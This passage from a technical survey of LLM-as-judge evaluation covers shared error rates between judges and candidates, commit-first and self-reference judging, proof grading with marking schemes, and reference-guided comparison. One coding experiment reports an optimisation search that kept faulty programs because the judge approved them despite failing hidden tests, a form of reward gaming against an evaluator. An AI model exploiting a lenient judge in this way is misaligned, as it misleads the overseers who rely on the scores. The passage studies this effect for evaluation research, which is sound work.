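The judge rejects a correct candidate whenever its own answer is wrong, so the false-negative rate is 1 − s. It accepts a wrong candidate only if its own answer is wrong and the two coincide, so the false-positive rate is (1 − s)m. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

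cs / (cs + (1 − c)(1 − s)m)

If half of the candidates are correct (c = 0.5), the results are these:

| Solve accuracy s | Chance of coinciding m | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 10% | 2% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 10% | 6% | 94% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% | 12% | 77% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 60% | 36% | 53% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |

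A judge that solves only 40% of the questions can still be a useful filter if wrong answers are scattered, although it discards most of the correct candidates. If every wrong answer is the same wrong answer, only 40% of what it accepts is correct, which is worse than accepting everything. The break-even point does not depend on c. Matching beats accepting everything when s is greater than (1 − s)m, or equivalently when

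s > m / (1 + m)

With m = 0.2 the judge needs to solve more than 17% of the questions, and with m = 1 more than half.

### Zhou's bound

In practice, questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, so successes are not independent. Zhou derived a limit that doesn't need this assumption. A judge that accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only by having produced that answer itself, which means it got the question wrong. If s_w is its solve accuracy on the questions where the candidate is wrong, then

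false-positive rate ≤ 1 − s_w

The bound requires the judge to reach its answer independently of the candidate. It also requires measuring solve accuracy on the questions the candidate got wrong, because the judge's accuracy there can be much lower than its overall accuracy. In the worst case, all of the judge's mistakes fall on those questions, and the limit becomes (1 − s) / (1 − c). For a judge that solves 93% of the questions and a student that fails 80% of them, as in Zhou's main experiment, this is about 9%. If the student fails only 10%, the limit is 70%, so a high overall solve accuracy guarantees little when the candidates come from a strong model.

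Zhou's figures also allow a rough estimate of m. The blind solver accepted 97% of the student's correct answers, so it must have solved about 97% of those questions. Since it solved 93% overall, it must have solved about 92% of the questions the student got wrong. It was therefore wrong on about 8% of those questions but accepted only about 1% of the student's wrong answers, so m is roughly one in eight. The answers are whole numbers, so each question has many possible wrong answers.

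### Selection favors shared mistakes

The relevant value of m is the one for the answers a system keeps, and selection raises it. For the judge with s = 0.4, m = 0.2 and c = 0.5, 77% of accepted answers are correct. The same judge could instead choose among 16 independent candidates per question and keep one that matches its own answer.

If the judge's answer is right, at least one of the 16 candidates almost certainly matches it. If the judge's answer is wrong, each candidate has a 10% chance of matching it (0.5 × 0.2), so the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. Only 45% of the kept answers are then correct, less than the 50% expected from picking a candidate at random. For a judge with s = 0.9, the share falls from 98% to 92%. As the number of candidates grows, the share approaches s. Real samples from one model repeat one another, so the share usually falls more slowly than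 this, but it still falls.

Training can raise m more directly. When the judge is wrong, it rewards answers that repeat its mistake, so the student may learn to make it too. Blind solving kept false positives near zero in Zhou's training experiments, but the solver was right on most questions, which left few mistakes for the student to learn.

### How often models share a wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured m almost exactly as defined here. It used many models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to calculate how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

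| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than would be expected by chance. At these rates, the break-even solve accuracy would be 30% to 38% if successes were independent.

Related models share more mistakes. On the HuggingFace questions, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, two Llama models, one based on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But accuracy could matter more than whether the models are related. When both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on HELM was about 13.5 points higher, while sharing a developer added only 2.2. Choosing a judge from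 another company therefore gives limited protection against shared mistakes when both models are strong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Their measure of similarity corrects for accuracy and uses the probabilities a model assigns to each option. Similarity also affected judges that had no reference and were not asked to commit to an answer. Nine judges graded free-text answers from 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen 2.5 7B to be correct, but 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama scored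 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 41%.

Newer models still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), frontier judges from different companies had a mean error correlation of 0.42 on the answer pairs of RewardBench, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Six frontier judges were equivalent to only 1.88 independent ones. Adding five open models, which were less accurate but made different mistakes, raised the equivalent number to 3.83. These figures measure errors in verdicts rather than solutions, so they are indirect evidence about m.

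Models can share errors even more often in a specialized subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, less than the best single model (90.5%), even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If a judge and a candidate shared errors that often, the judge would need to solve about 47% of the questions to break even.

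One reason for shared errors is that some questions have a tempting wrong answer. On the price question from earlier, most solvers who go wrong will assume the two changes cancel and answer 100, so m may be close to 1 even though any number is possible. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to separate this effect from similarity between particular models. They compared all 703 pairs among 38 models on ten benchmarks, including GSM8K and graduate-level science questions. For each pair, they counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer, out of all the cases in which at least one was wrong. They then subtracted the rate expected from the two models' accuracy and from how often the other 36 models gave each wrong answer, and rescaled the difference so that its maximum was 1.

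The excess was positive on average, but smaller for pairs whose ordinary writing differed more in structure. Tieman and Markou measured this difference by compressing replies from both models together, because texts that share more structure compress better as a pair. The excess fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference on its own. A developer could use this measure to look for a judge that makes different errors, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected, and they did not test whether choosing models this way improves a combined system.

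Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same option, and in six of the seven, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases are too rare to explain the high values of m, but when nearly all models choose the same option and it differs from the key, that is a reason to check the key.

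### When the judge's answers become the key

Kim and colleagues also tested how shared errors affect a leaderboard. They picked the most accurate model from each company or architecture, treated its answers as the answer key and graded all the other models against them. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A flawless model would score s, the judge's own accuracy, because it would lose a mark on every question the judge got wrong.

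The independence formula does not predict this pattern. For a judge with s = 0.9, a candidate with c = 0.5 and m = 0.6, it gives a measured accuracy of 48%, below the true 50%. If the judge instead solves every question the weaker model solves, it never rejects a correct answer but still accepts 60% of the wrong answers on the 10% of questions it fails. The measured accuracy is then 56%. The overstatement Kim and colleagues observed is closer to this second case, so for candidates weaker than the judge, the formula's false-negative rate is probably too high and its false-positive rate too low.

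### Can a judge grade what it cannot solve?

In 2024, two groups asked whether a model that struggles to answer a question also struggles to grade answers to it. In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo grade answers to mathematics competition questions and logic puzzles without a reference. It misgraded 10% to 46% of the answers, depending on the test and on which model had written them. The group took this as evidence, though not definitive evidence, that models struggle to grade answers to questions they find hard.

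In five of the eight combinations of test and answering model that White and colleagues report, the judge made more errors than it would have by giving the same verdict every time. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, answered only 14% of the AIME questions correctly, so rejecting all its answers would have produced an error rate of 14%. When it judged its own answers, its error rate was 21%, and its verdicts implied an accuracy of 36%. The tests were short, however, and all the results come from one judge and one prompt.

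White and colleagues also named two exceptions. Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check, and a judge that has the correct answer doesn't need to solve the problem.

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, gave judges two answers to a mathematics problem and asked them whether both, neither or only one was correct, and if only one, which. The best judge overall, Llama 3.1 70B, was right 90% of the time on GSM8K but only 61% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The four strongest judges recognized pairs of correct answers more than 95% of the time and did worst when both answers were wrong. When only one answer was correct, they tended to choose the answer from the model that was generally better at the task. When the weaker model was right, they often chose its answer less than 20% of the time.

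For each of the four judges, the solve accuracies of the judge and the two candidate models explained at least 85% of the variation in how well the judge graded. Much of this relationship could come from the candidates alone, because better candidates produce more pairs of correct answers, which were the easiest to judge. It is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that judges can't grade what they can't solve. Stephan and colleagues also found that using the judge model as a third solver and taking a majority vote of the three answers was on average at least as accurate as having it choose between the two candidates' answers.

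### Tying the verdict to the judge's own answer

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a judge grades a question accurately because it can solve that question. Averages over whole datasets cannot show this, so the study compared results question by question. It tested 11 judges, including Llama 3.1 405B and several Gemini, Gemma and Mistral models, on 21 tasks with 100 questions each. Three models, mostly weaker than the judges, wrote the candidate answers.

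On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89 as a judge on the questions it could answer and 33 on those it couldn't. F1 combines the share of correct candidates a judge accepts with the share of its acceptances that are right. Some of this apparent link between solving and judging may have come from the candidates, which were also right more often on the questions the judge could answer. Lin and colleagues therefore split the results into four cases, by whether the judge's own answer was right and whether the candidate was right.

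Most judges did better when the candidate was correct, whether or not they could answer the question themselves. They had a strong bias towards the verdict "correct". On MMLU-Pro, the share of candidates they passed was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right. A judge with this bias can score well on correct candidates even if it can't answer the question. Wrong candidates on questions the judge can solve are a more revealing test, and even Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% on them.

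To measure the link itself, Lin and colleagues used a partial correlation, which removes the effect of whether the candidate was right. Let G be 1 if the judge answers the question correctly, J be 1 if its verdict is right and A be 1 if the candidate is correct, and let r stand for the ordinary correlation between two of them. Then

r(G, J | A) = [r(G, J) − r(G, A) r(J, A)] / √[(1 − r(G, A)²)(1 − r(J, A)²)]

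They compared ordinary step-by-step judging with self-reference, using a prompt that also told the judge to solve the question again before comparing. Averaged over the 11 judges, the partial correlations were these:

| Dataset | Step-by-step judging | Self-reference |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| MT-Bench Writing | 0.28 | 0.79 |

With self-reference, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 combinations of judge and dataset had a correlation above 0.5, compared with none without it.

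A higher correlation means that the judge's verdicts tend to be right where its own answers are right and wrong where they are wrong, which does not by itself make it a better judge. On MMLU-Pro, self-reference improved the F1 score only for judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues stress that this threshold will vary between datasets. The threshold is also a stricter test than the break-even point above, because self-reference had to beat a judge that already had some ability to tell right from wrong, rather than one that accepts everything. Similarly, the judges tested by Krumdick and colleagues gained nothing from self-reference on the questions they had answered incorrectly.

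The shared-error rate may explain why the correlation rose most on MT-Bench Writing. When the judge and the candidate are wrong in different ways, comparing their answers still leads to the right verdict, which weakens the link between solving and judging. There are few different ways to be wrong on MT-Bench Writing because its labels record human preferences between replies, whereas an MMLU-Pro question can have nine wrong options.

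Self-reference makes a judge's verdicts depend more on what it can solve, so solve accuracy on a benchmark becomes a better guide to choosing a judge. Lin and colleagues tested only judges that graded one answer at a time, and none of them is a current frontier model.

### Two coding tasks with opposite results

Gozel tested commit-first judging in a search for high-scoring programs. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight candidate programs per round for 12 rounds, or 96 in all. Half of each program's score came from unit tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which used a standard template from the DeepEval framework. The two highest-scoring programs in each round were the starting point for the next. A separate set of hidden tests, which did not influence the search, measured whether the programs were correct.

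A program counted as wrongly approved if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests. Gozel ran the search twice, with different random seeds, for each of four small Python tasks. On two of them Sonnet wrote correct code from the start, so there was nothing to exploit. The other two gave these results:

| Task and judge | Wrongly approved, of 96 | Share of hidden tests passed in the last round |
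|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals, default judge | 90 and 93 | 0.67 in both runs |
| Merging intervals, commit-first | 0 and 0 | 1.00 in both runs |
| Reading durations, default judge | 37 and 41 | 1.00 in both runs |
| Reading durations, commit-first | 50 and 75 | 0.96 in one run, 0.67 in the other |

The first task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. For example, the intervals 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 share an endpoint, so they become 1 to 3. The winning program also merged 1 to 2 with 3 to 4, which do not touch, and none of the visible tests covered such a case. The default judge found the faulty line, described what it did and gave it as a reason for full marks. A stricter setting that turned the judge's score into a pass or fail did not help either, and the programs ended with a perfect score from the evaluator but 0.83 on the hidden tests.

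In commit-first judging, Opus wrote its own solution once, before scoring any candidates, then compared each one with it. Its solution to the interval task was correct, and it no longer approved incorrect programs.

The judge's solution to the duration task was wrong. The program was supposed to read durations written as text, but the judge's version accepted malformed input and passed only 0.67 of the hidden tests. In one run the candidates also finished at 0.67, but the evaluator gave them 0.99. Under the default judge, both runs recovered and produced fully correct programs by the last round, so committing to a solution first made the final result worse as well as the count. Zhou's smallest judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, also did worse when it had to commit first.

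These judges compared programs without an exact match, so Zhou's bound does not strictly apply to them. The duration task still shows the selection effect described above, in which candidates that agree with the judge's mistake survive and later rounds build on them.

### Measuring solve accuracy in advance

Gozel then asked each judge to solve each task three times and scored the solutions with the hidden tests. This cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

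| Judge | Merging intervals | Reading durations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Haiku was also much harder to fool on the interval task, wrongly approving only 4 of 96 programs with the default template, compared with 90 and 93 for Opus. Opus's failed solutions contained versions of the same misunderstanding about touching intervals, which explains why it praised the faulty line. Gozel concludes that reliability depends on both the judge and the task, and does not simply increase with model size.

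The test gave clear evidence that committing first would be risky on the duration task. On the interval task, Opus solved the problem in only one of three attempts, which would make it a poor source of reference solutions, yet commit-first judging worked perfectly in both runs. Opus probably happened to commit to a correct solution each time, but Gozel began recording the committed solutions only after the first runs, so not every run has a record. If each attempt had a one-in-three chance of being right, the chance of two correct commitments in a row was one in nine. A single solution determined the comparison for all 96 candidates, so if Opus had committed to a faulty one, the interval task could have turned out like the duration task.

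Three attempts are too few to measure solve accuracy well. A judge that solves a task half the time will succeed in all three attempts one time in eight. More attempts would still take little compute, but the test needs hidden checks or verified answers for at least a sample of the tasks. The test also doesn't measure m, so it cannot show how often the judge's mistakes will coincide with the candidates'.

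The experiment was small, with one program generator, one family of judges and only two tasks on which errors were possible. Each result for Haiku comes from a single run, and the final match between the candidates' score and the judge's own appeared in only one of two runs. Gozel also found that two hidden tests required behavior that the task descriptions never mentioned, but removing them did not change any count of wrongly approved programs.

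## Do references help with proofs and with questions that have many good answers?

Commit-first judging needs a final answer to compare with another, and a proof doesn't have one. For example, if the task is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every positive integer n, correct and incorrect proofs can both end with the same conclusion, because the question already states it. Some proof problems do ask for an answer, but a candidate can get it right without a valid proof. One problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) asks for all pairs of positive integers a and b with a certain property. The only such pair is a = b = 1, but a candidate can guess it and then give an invalid argument that there are no others. A correct proof may also look nothing like the reference because it uses a different method.

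### Reference solutions and marking schemes

A reference solution shows one way to prove the result. A marking scheme assigns points to each part of a proof, usually out of a total of 7.

Suppose the reference for the divisibility problem factors n³ − n into (n − 1)n(n + 1). The factors are three consecutive integers, so one is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even, which makes the product a multiple of 6. A marking scheme based on this solution might give 3 points for proving divisibility by 3, 3 for divisibility by 2, and 1 for combining the two.

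Suppose a candidate uses induction. The expression is 0 when n = 1, and going from n to n + 1 adds 3n(n + 1). The candidate points out the factor of 3 and says the added amount is a multiple of 6, but never shows that n(n + 1) is even. Under the scheme, this proof earns 3 points because it establishes divisibility by 3 but not by 2. A judge with only the reference solution might give 0 because the factorization is missing, or 7 because the algebra is correct and the conclusion is true. A badly written scheme could also lead to the wrong grade. If it gave the first 3 points for the factorization itself, the candidate would get nothing for a valid partial result.

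*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) includes a real marking scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The scheme awards 2 of the 7 points for a final lemma and accepts either of two quite different proofs of it. It limits a proof with a flawed lemma to 5 points and gives no points for checking particular examples.

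### Which of the two helps more?

Ma and colleagues collected 145 problems from six competitions and had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each write a proof for every problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote a marking scheme for each problem from the official solutions, and the researchers' experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable. Five people with olympiad or similar experience then graded the 435 proofs, using the schemes as a guide rather than a checklist so they could credit other valid approaches. Most of the proofs were poor, and the median score was 1.

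Six judges graded the same proofs with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. The table shows how far their scores were from the experts' on average, in points out of 7:

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
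| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The reference solution reduced every judge's error, but the marking scheme reduced it much more. DeepSeek-R1's error barely fell with the reference solution but fell by more than 1.5 points with the marking scheme.

Adding the reference to the scheme helped only o3. The other five judges had slightly larger errors with both, although several of these differences are within the margins of error. All six judges gave higher scores when they had both, which may explain these results. With the scheme alone, o3 scored 0.38 points below the experts on average, so the increase brought its average almost exactly to theirs. Four of the others were already too generous and became more so.

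With neither aid, all six judges scored the proofs too high, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. o3 gave full marks to a proof of a Putnam problem and called it essentially correct. With both aids, it found that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the same proof 1 point. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which o3's two scores differed most and found that 80% combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental logical error.

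The judge's ability to solve the problem seems to matter here too. On problems where o3 could not write a good proof itself, its unaided scores averaged 1.4 points higher than its scores with both aids. On problems it could solve, they averaged 0.9 points lower. But the proofs being graded also tend to be worse on problems o3 can't solve, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of proof quality.

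The marking scheme helps partly because the human graders had used it too, as with the references that Krumdick and colleagues tested. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead, o3 agreed with the experts less, whether o3 or another model had written the scheme.

The best instructions depended on the judge. o3 had a lower average error when the prompt let it give equivalent credit for other approaches (0.96) than when it had to follow the scheme literally (1.10). Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better with the literal instruction, perhaps because it limited how generously they could grade.

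The best design overall used o3 with both aids and the flexible instruction, and took the median of five runs. Its average error was 0.93. Ma and colleagues also used this design to pick the best of 16 proofs by o3 for each of 29 new problems. The proofs it picked had an average human score of 4.14, compared with 4.62 for the best available proofs and 2.48 for those picked by a judge that only labeled proofs correct or incorrect. A judge that gives only two labels often has to choose arbitrarily among proofs with the same label.

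### Deriving a scheme from several solutions

In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge can benefit from a grading scheme that the human graders did not use. They collected many solutions to each problem from an online forum. Gemini 2.5 Pro grouped these by approach and picked the group closest to the candidate solution. It then broke that approach into its main steps, divided 7 points among them, and graded the candidate with the resulting scheme.

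In a variant, the model awarded points for milestones instead. A milestone is an intermediate statement, which a candidate reaches by proving it or an equivalent statement. In the divisibility example, "n³ − n is even" is a milestone, while "factor the expression" is a step of one particular proof.

One set of candidates came from MathArena, a platform that publishes human-graded model solutions to recent competitions. The other consisted of 90 proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro of problems from the IMO Shortlist, the pool from which the olympiad's problems come. These were the average errors, again in points out of 7:

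| Information used by the judge | MathArena | IMO Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Closest reference solutions | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Scheme derived from those solutions | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Scheme based on milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |

Giving every proof the average human grade would produce an error of about 1.87 on MathArena and 1.68 on the Shortlist. The judge without help had a larger error than this on both sets, and on MathArena its error was still larger when it had the reference solutions. The improvement came from the derived schemes. The extra computation does not explain it, because averaging repeated runs brought no consistent gain.

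The unaided judge could still tell complete proofs from incomplete ones quite well, but it almost never gave a score below 3, even to proofs that made no progress. Mahdavi and colleagues argue that a judge may struggle to measure partial progress if it cannot complete the proof using the candidate's approach, even when it can solve the problem another way. This also limits solve-first protocols, because a judge's own proof can be correct and still be of little help in grading an unfinished proof that takes a different approach.

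### Proof grading in 2026

Current judges still have trouble with partial credit. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 candidate solutions by planting errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones. Two human experts agreed with each other at 0.76. Of the 14 models tested, none exceeded 0.53 when given only the problem and the candidate solution, and none reached 0.70 when given both a reference solution and a marking scheme.

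The two aids together raised kappa by only 0.06 on average. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B did better without the aids, because they often failed to follow the reference and invented content. The gain may be small partly because the researchers made the candidates by planting one error in a reference solution. Such a candidate matches the reference almost everywhere, so a quick comparison will find little wrong. Because the candidates follow the reference so closely, the experiment also cannot show how judges treat a proof that uses a different approach.

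Ospanov and colleagues got better results by changing how the judge uses the aids. The judge writes a justification for every possible grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair these justifications are, focusing on the promising or uncertain ones. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa rose to 0.63, compared with 0.46 for the best majority vote over 16 ordinary runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which already had a kappa of 0.66, did not improve.

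Deciding whether a proof passes is easier than assigning partial credit. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave judges a reference solution but no marking scheme and counted a score of 6 or 7 as a pass. The proofs came from IMO-GradingBench, which has 1,000 expert-graded proofs of 30 olympiad-style problems. On a sample of 200, the ordinary kappa between judge and human was 0.72 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 0.65 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-OSS-120B cost about a hundredth as much as Opus. Its 0.72 came from the best of four runs, but its average agreement rate over all four (85%) was about the same as Opus's in a single run.

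All of these judges had the reference solution, so the experiment does not show how much it contributed. Grayzel cites another study, in which cheap judges without references were about 10% less accurate than frontier ones, and suggests that a reference can partly make up for using a weaker judge.

The human grader had failed about one in seven of the proofs that three cheap judges all passed. The grader had given most of these failed proofs a 4 or 5. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round a substantial but incomplete proof down to 1 or up to a pass. Other disagreements concerned conventions, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. A reference solution doesn't settle such questions unless someone writes the convention down.

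Good marking schemes are hard to write. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that MathArena now has Gemini 3.1 Pro write them from several reference solutions. The first versions were too poor for several problems, and small flaws in wording often misled the judges, becoming a major source of disagreement with human graders. MathArena uses three judges from different companies. When their scores agree to within a point, it takes the lowest, because it has found judges too generous.

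### How to prompt for the comparison

A judge can use a reference without a long procedure. The workshop paper *Rethinking LLM Judges* (2026) compared grading prompts for five models on IMO-GradingBench and graded solutions to Putnam problems. Telling a judge to reason freely before scoring often made its grades less consistent and did not significantly change its agreement with people. Giving the reasoning a fixed structure restored consistency and often improved agreement, especially for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

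With the most reliable prompt, the judge explicitly compared the student's solution with the reference in a single call. This prompt was among the three best for all five models and the best for three of them. It also beat more elaborate methods, including one in which models debate the grade. Mahdavi and colleagues did get gains from a process of several steps, but they used the additional steps to build a new standard out of reference solutions, whereas a debate only adds discussion of the same material.

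*Mixture of Graders* (2026) extended the comparison to 13 strategies. Explicit comparison was again the best single choice on average, but in 76% of cases a different strategy was best for the particular problem. That figure alone does not show that the strategy should vary by problem, because if all 13 were equally good and differed only by luck, the one chosen in advance would fail to come first 92% of the time. Better evidence comes from a small model trained to pick a strategy based on the problem and its reference. It reduced the average squared error by up to 28% compared with the best fixed strategy.

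### When a reference makes a judge accuse correct sentences

Mathematicians broadly agree on what makes a proof valid, even when proofs take different approaches, but two good summaries of the same article can differ in what they include. Suppose an article reports that a flood closed a bridge and a school. The reference summary mentions only the bridge, and the candidate mentions only the school. The candidate is accurate, but a judge that uses the reference as its evidence will find no support for it.

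Kumar and colleagues observed this effect on FRANK, a dataset of news summaries in which people have marked the factual errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for errors in each summary with the original article, a human-written reference summary, both or neither:

| Material shown with the summary | Sentences with errors flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
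| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The reference alone did not help. Giving the judge the reference along with the article removed most of the article's benefit, because the judge went back to flagging most of the correct sentences. Kumar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a judge given both relies mainly on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the relevant passage in a long one.

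Adding a reference to the source material raised the same judge's balanced accuracy by 5 percentage points on the HaluEval questions, which have a single correct answer, but lowered it by 15 points on the summaries. The difference remained when the researchers repeated both experiments with new runs, but the result for summaries comes from one judge and one dataset. The procedure also raised the number of accusations in every condition, because an accusation counted if it appeared in any of three runs.

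### Comparing two replies with a reference

References are more helpful when the judge only has to choose between two replies. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* tested this with 11 open models on five datasets of human preferences, covering chat, summaries and other instructions. GPT-4o wrote the references. The table shows how often the judges chose the reply that people preferred, averaged over judges and datasets:

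| Prompt | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no reference | 72.3% |
| Improved prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
| Judge's own answer as the reference | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o reference, little guidance | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o reference, "choose the more similar reply" | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o reference, detailed guidance | 79.1% |

Agreement rises by 6.8 points from the first row to the last. The improved prompt without a reference accounts for 1.4 of these, so the reference and the guidance on using it contributed about 5.4. With little guidance, the same references raised agreement by only 1.7 points over the basic prompt, hardly more than the judge's own answers did. The detailed prompt has the judge check facts against the reference, see how the reference satisfies the instruction, and mark down material that goes beyond it.

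Weak judges gained the most. Llama 3 8B improved from 60.1% to 77.5%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%. With the improved prompt, Qwen 2.5 14B scored slightly higher without the reference (83.3%) than with it (82.4%).

These references helped even on the dataset of summaries, where agreement was 71.0% with the improved prompt alone and 74.5% with the reference and detailed guidance. This is consistent with the result on news summaries. A judge that checks sentences one by one can treat every departure from the reference as an error. In a comparison, both replies usually depart from the reference, so a departure affects the verdict less. The two tests also measured different things, factual errors in one and people's preferences between summaries in the other.

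The same paper used reference-guided judging as a training signal. Two small models first learned to imitate reference replies by DeepSeek-V3, then judged pairs of their own replies and trained on the results. Llama 3 8B scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat replies, after judging with references and 67.5 after judging without them. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 70.0 and 65.1, respectively. Both gained substantially on coding and mathematics, but Qwen gained less on creative tasks, where resemblance to a reference is a weaker sign of quality. A stronger model judged the benchmark replies, so the scores are not direct evidence of human approval.

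### A reference made from the candidate

A fixed reference may penalize replies that are good in a different way. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead has a model improve each candidate and gives the judge the improved version as the reference. In one example, the task is to finish a story about a two-year-old eating an apple. The child chokes at a party in the human-written ending, while in the candidate he drops his apples and struggles to pick them up. Comparing these endings reveals little about how well the candidate is written. The revision keeps the dropped apples and improves the prose, so the remaining differences are more likely to reflect quality.

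In story writing, GPT-4's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.33 when it had no reference, 0.25 when it was given the human-written reference and 0.35 when it was given the revised candidate. In translation, where the original text leaves less freedom, the human-written reference and the revision worked equally well (0.45 each, against 0.43 without a reference).

For pairs of replies, the reviser picks one at random and improves it, using the other as guidance. GPT-4 then agreed with people at these rates:

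| Reference | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 70.9% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4's own reply | 81.5% | 67.7% | 79.9% |
| Candidate revised by GPT-4 | 83.0% | 72.9% | 79.0% |

The second row is self-reference, because GPT-4 is also the judge. The revision did better on two datasets and slightly worse on LLMBar.

A reference made by revising the candidate depends on that candidate, unlike the answer the judge writes itself in self-reference. If a candidate answers the price question with 100, the reviser may correct it to 96. But it may also accept the candidate's argument that the two changes cancel, and improve only the wording. The judge would then compare 100 with 100 and find that they agree. Cheng and colleagues found that models often solve problems less well after reading a wrong draft, so there is a real risk that the reviser will keep the mistake on difficult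 questions. We can't tell how often this happens from agreement with human preferences.

Making the reference by revising one of the two replies can also make pairwise grading unfair, because the reference may resemble that reply more closely than the other. Choosing which reply to revise at random balances this bias over many comparisons, but the bias can still change the result of an individual comparison.

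A reference that depends on the candidate answer is useful for judging tone, structure or storytelling, because it gives the judge a standard suited to the answer's aim. For judging correctness, it is safer to choose the closest of several references written without access to the candidate answer, as Mahdavi and colleagues did with proofs. Such a reference can use the same approach as the candidate answer without having copied its mistake.

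## What can be done when there is no reference and the judge cannot solve the problem?

Verified references and solve-first protocols cannot settle a question that has no answer key and that the judge cannot solve. Nobody has written down the answer to a new research problem, and a judge weaker than the model it grades will fail many questions that the model gets right.

A few of these problems are still easy to grade. For example, a short program can test whether a completed Sudoku grid obeys the rules, but most research questions have no such test.

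### Testing a solution on related questions

In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) grade a candidate solution by how much it helps a model answer a related question. They show the model the original question with the candidate solution, then ask it the related question, whose answer they know. For the price question, the related question might use a rise and a fall of 30%, which takes a price of 100 to 91. A candidate that multiplies 1.2 by 0.8 shows the model how to get 91, while one that cancels the two changes leads it towards 100.

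With n related questions and T runs on each, the candidate C gets the score

U(C) = (number of correct answers) / (nT)

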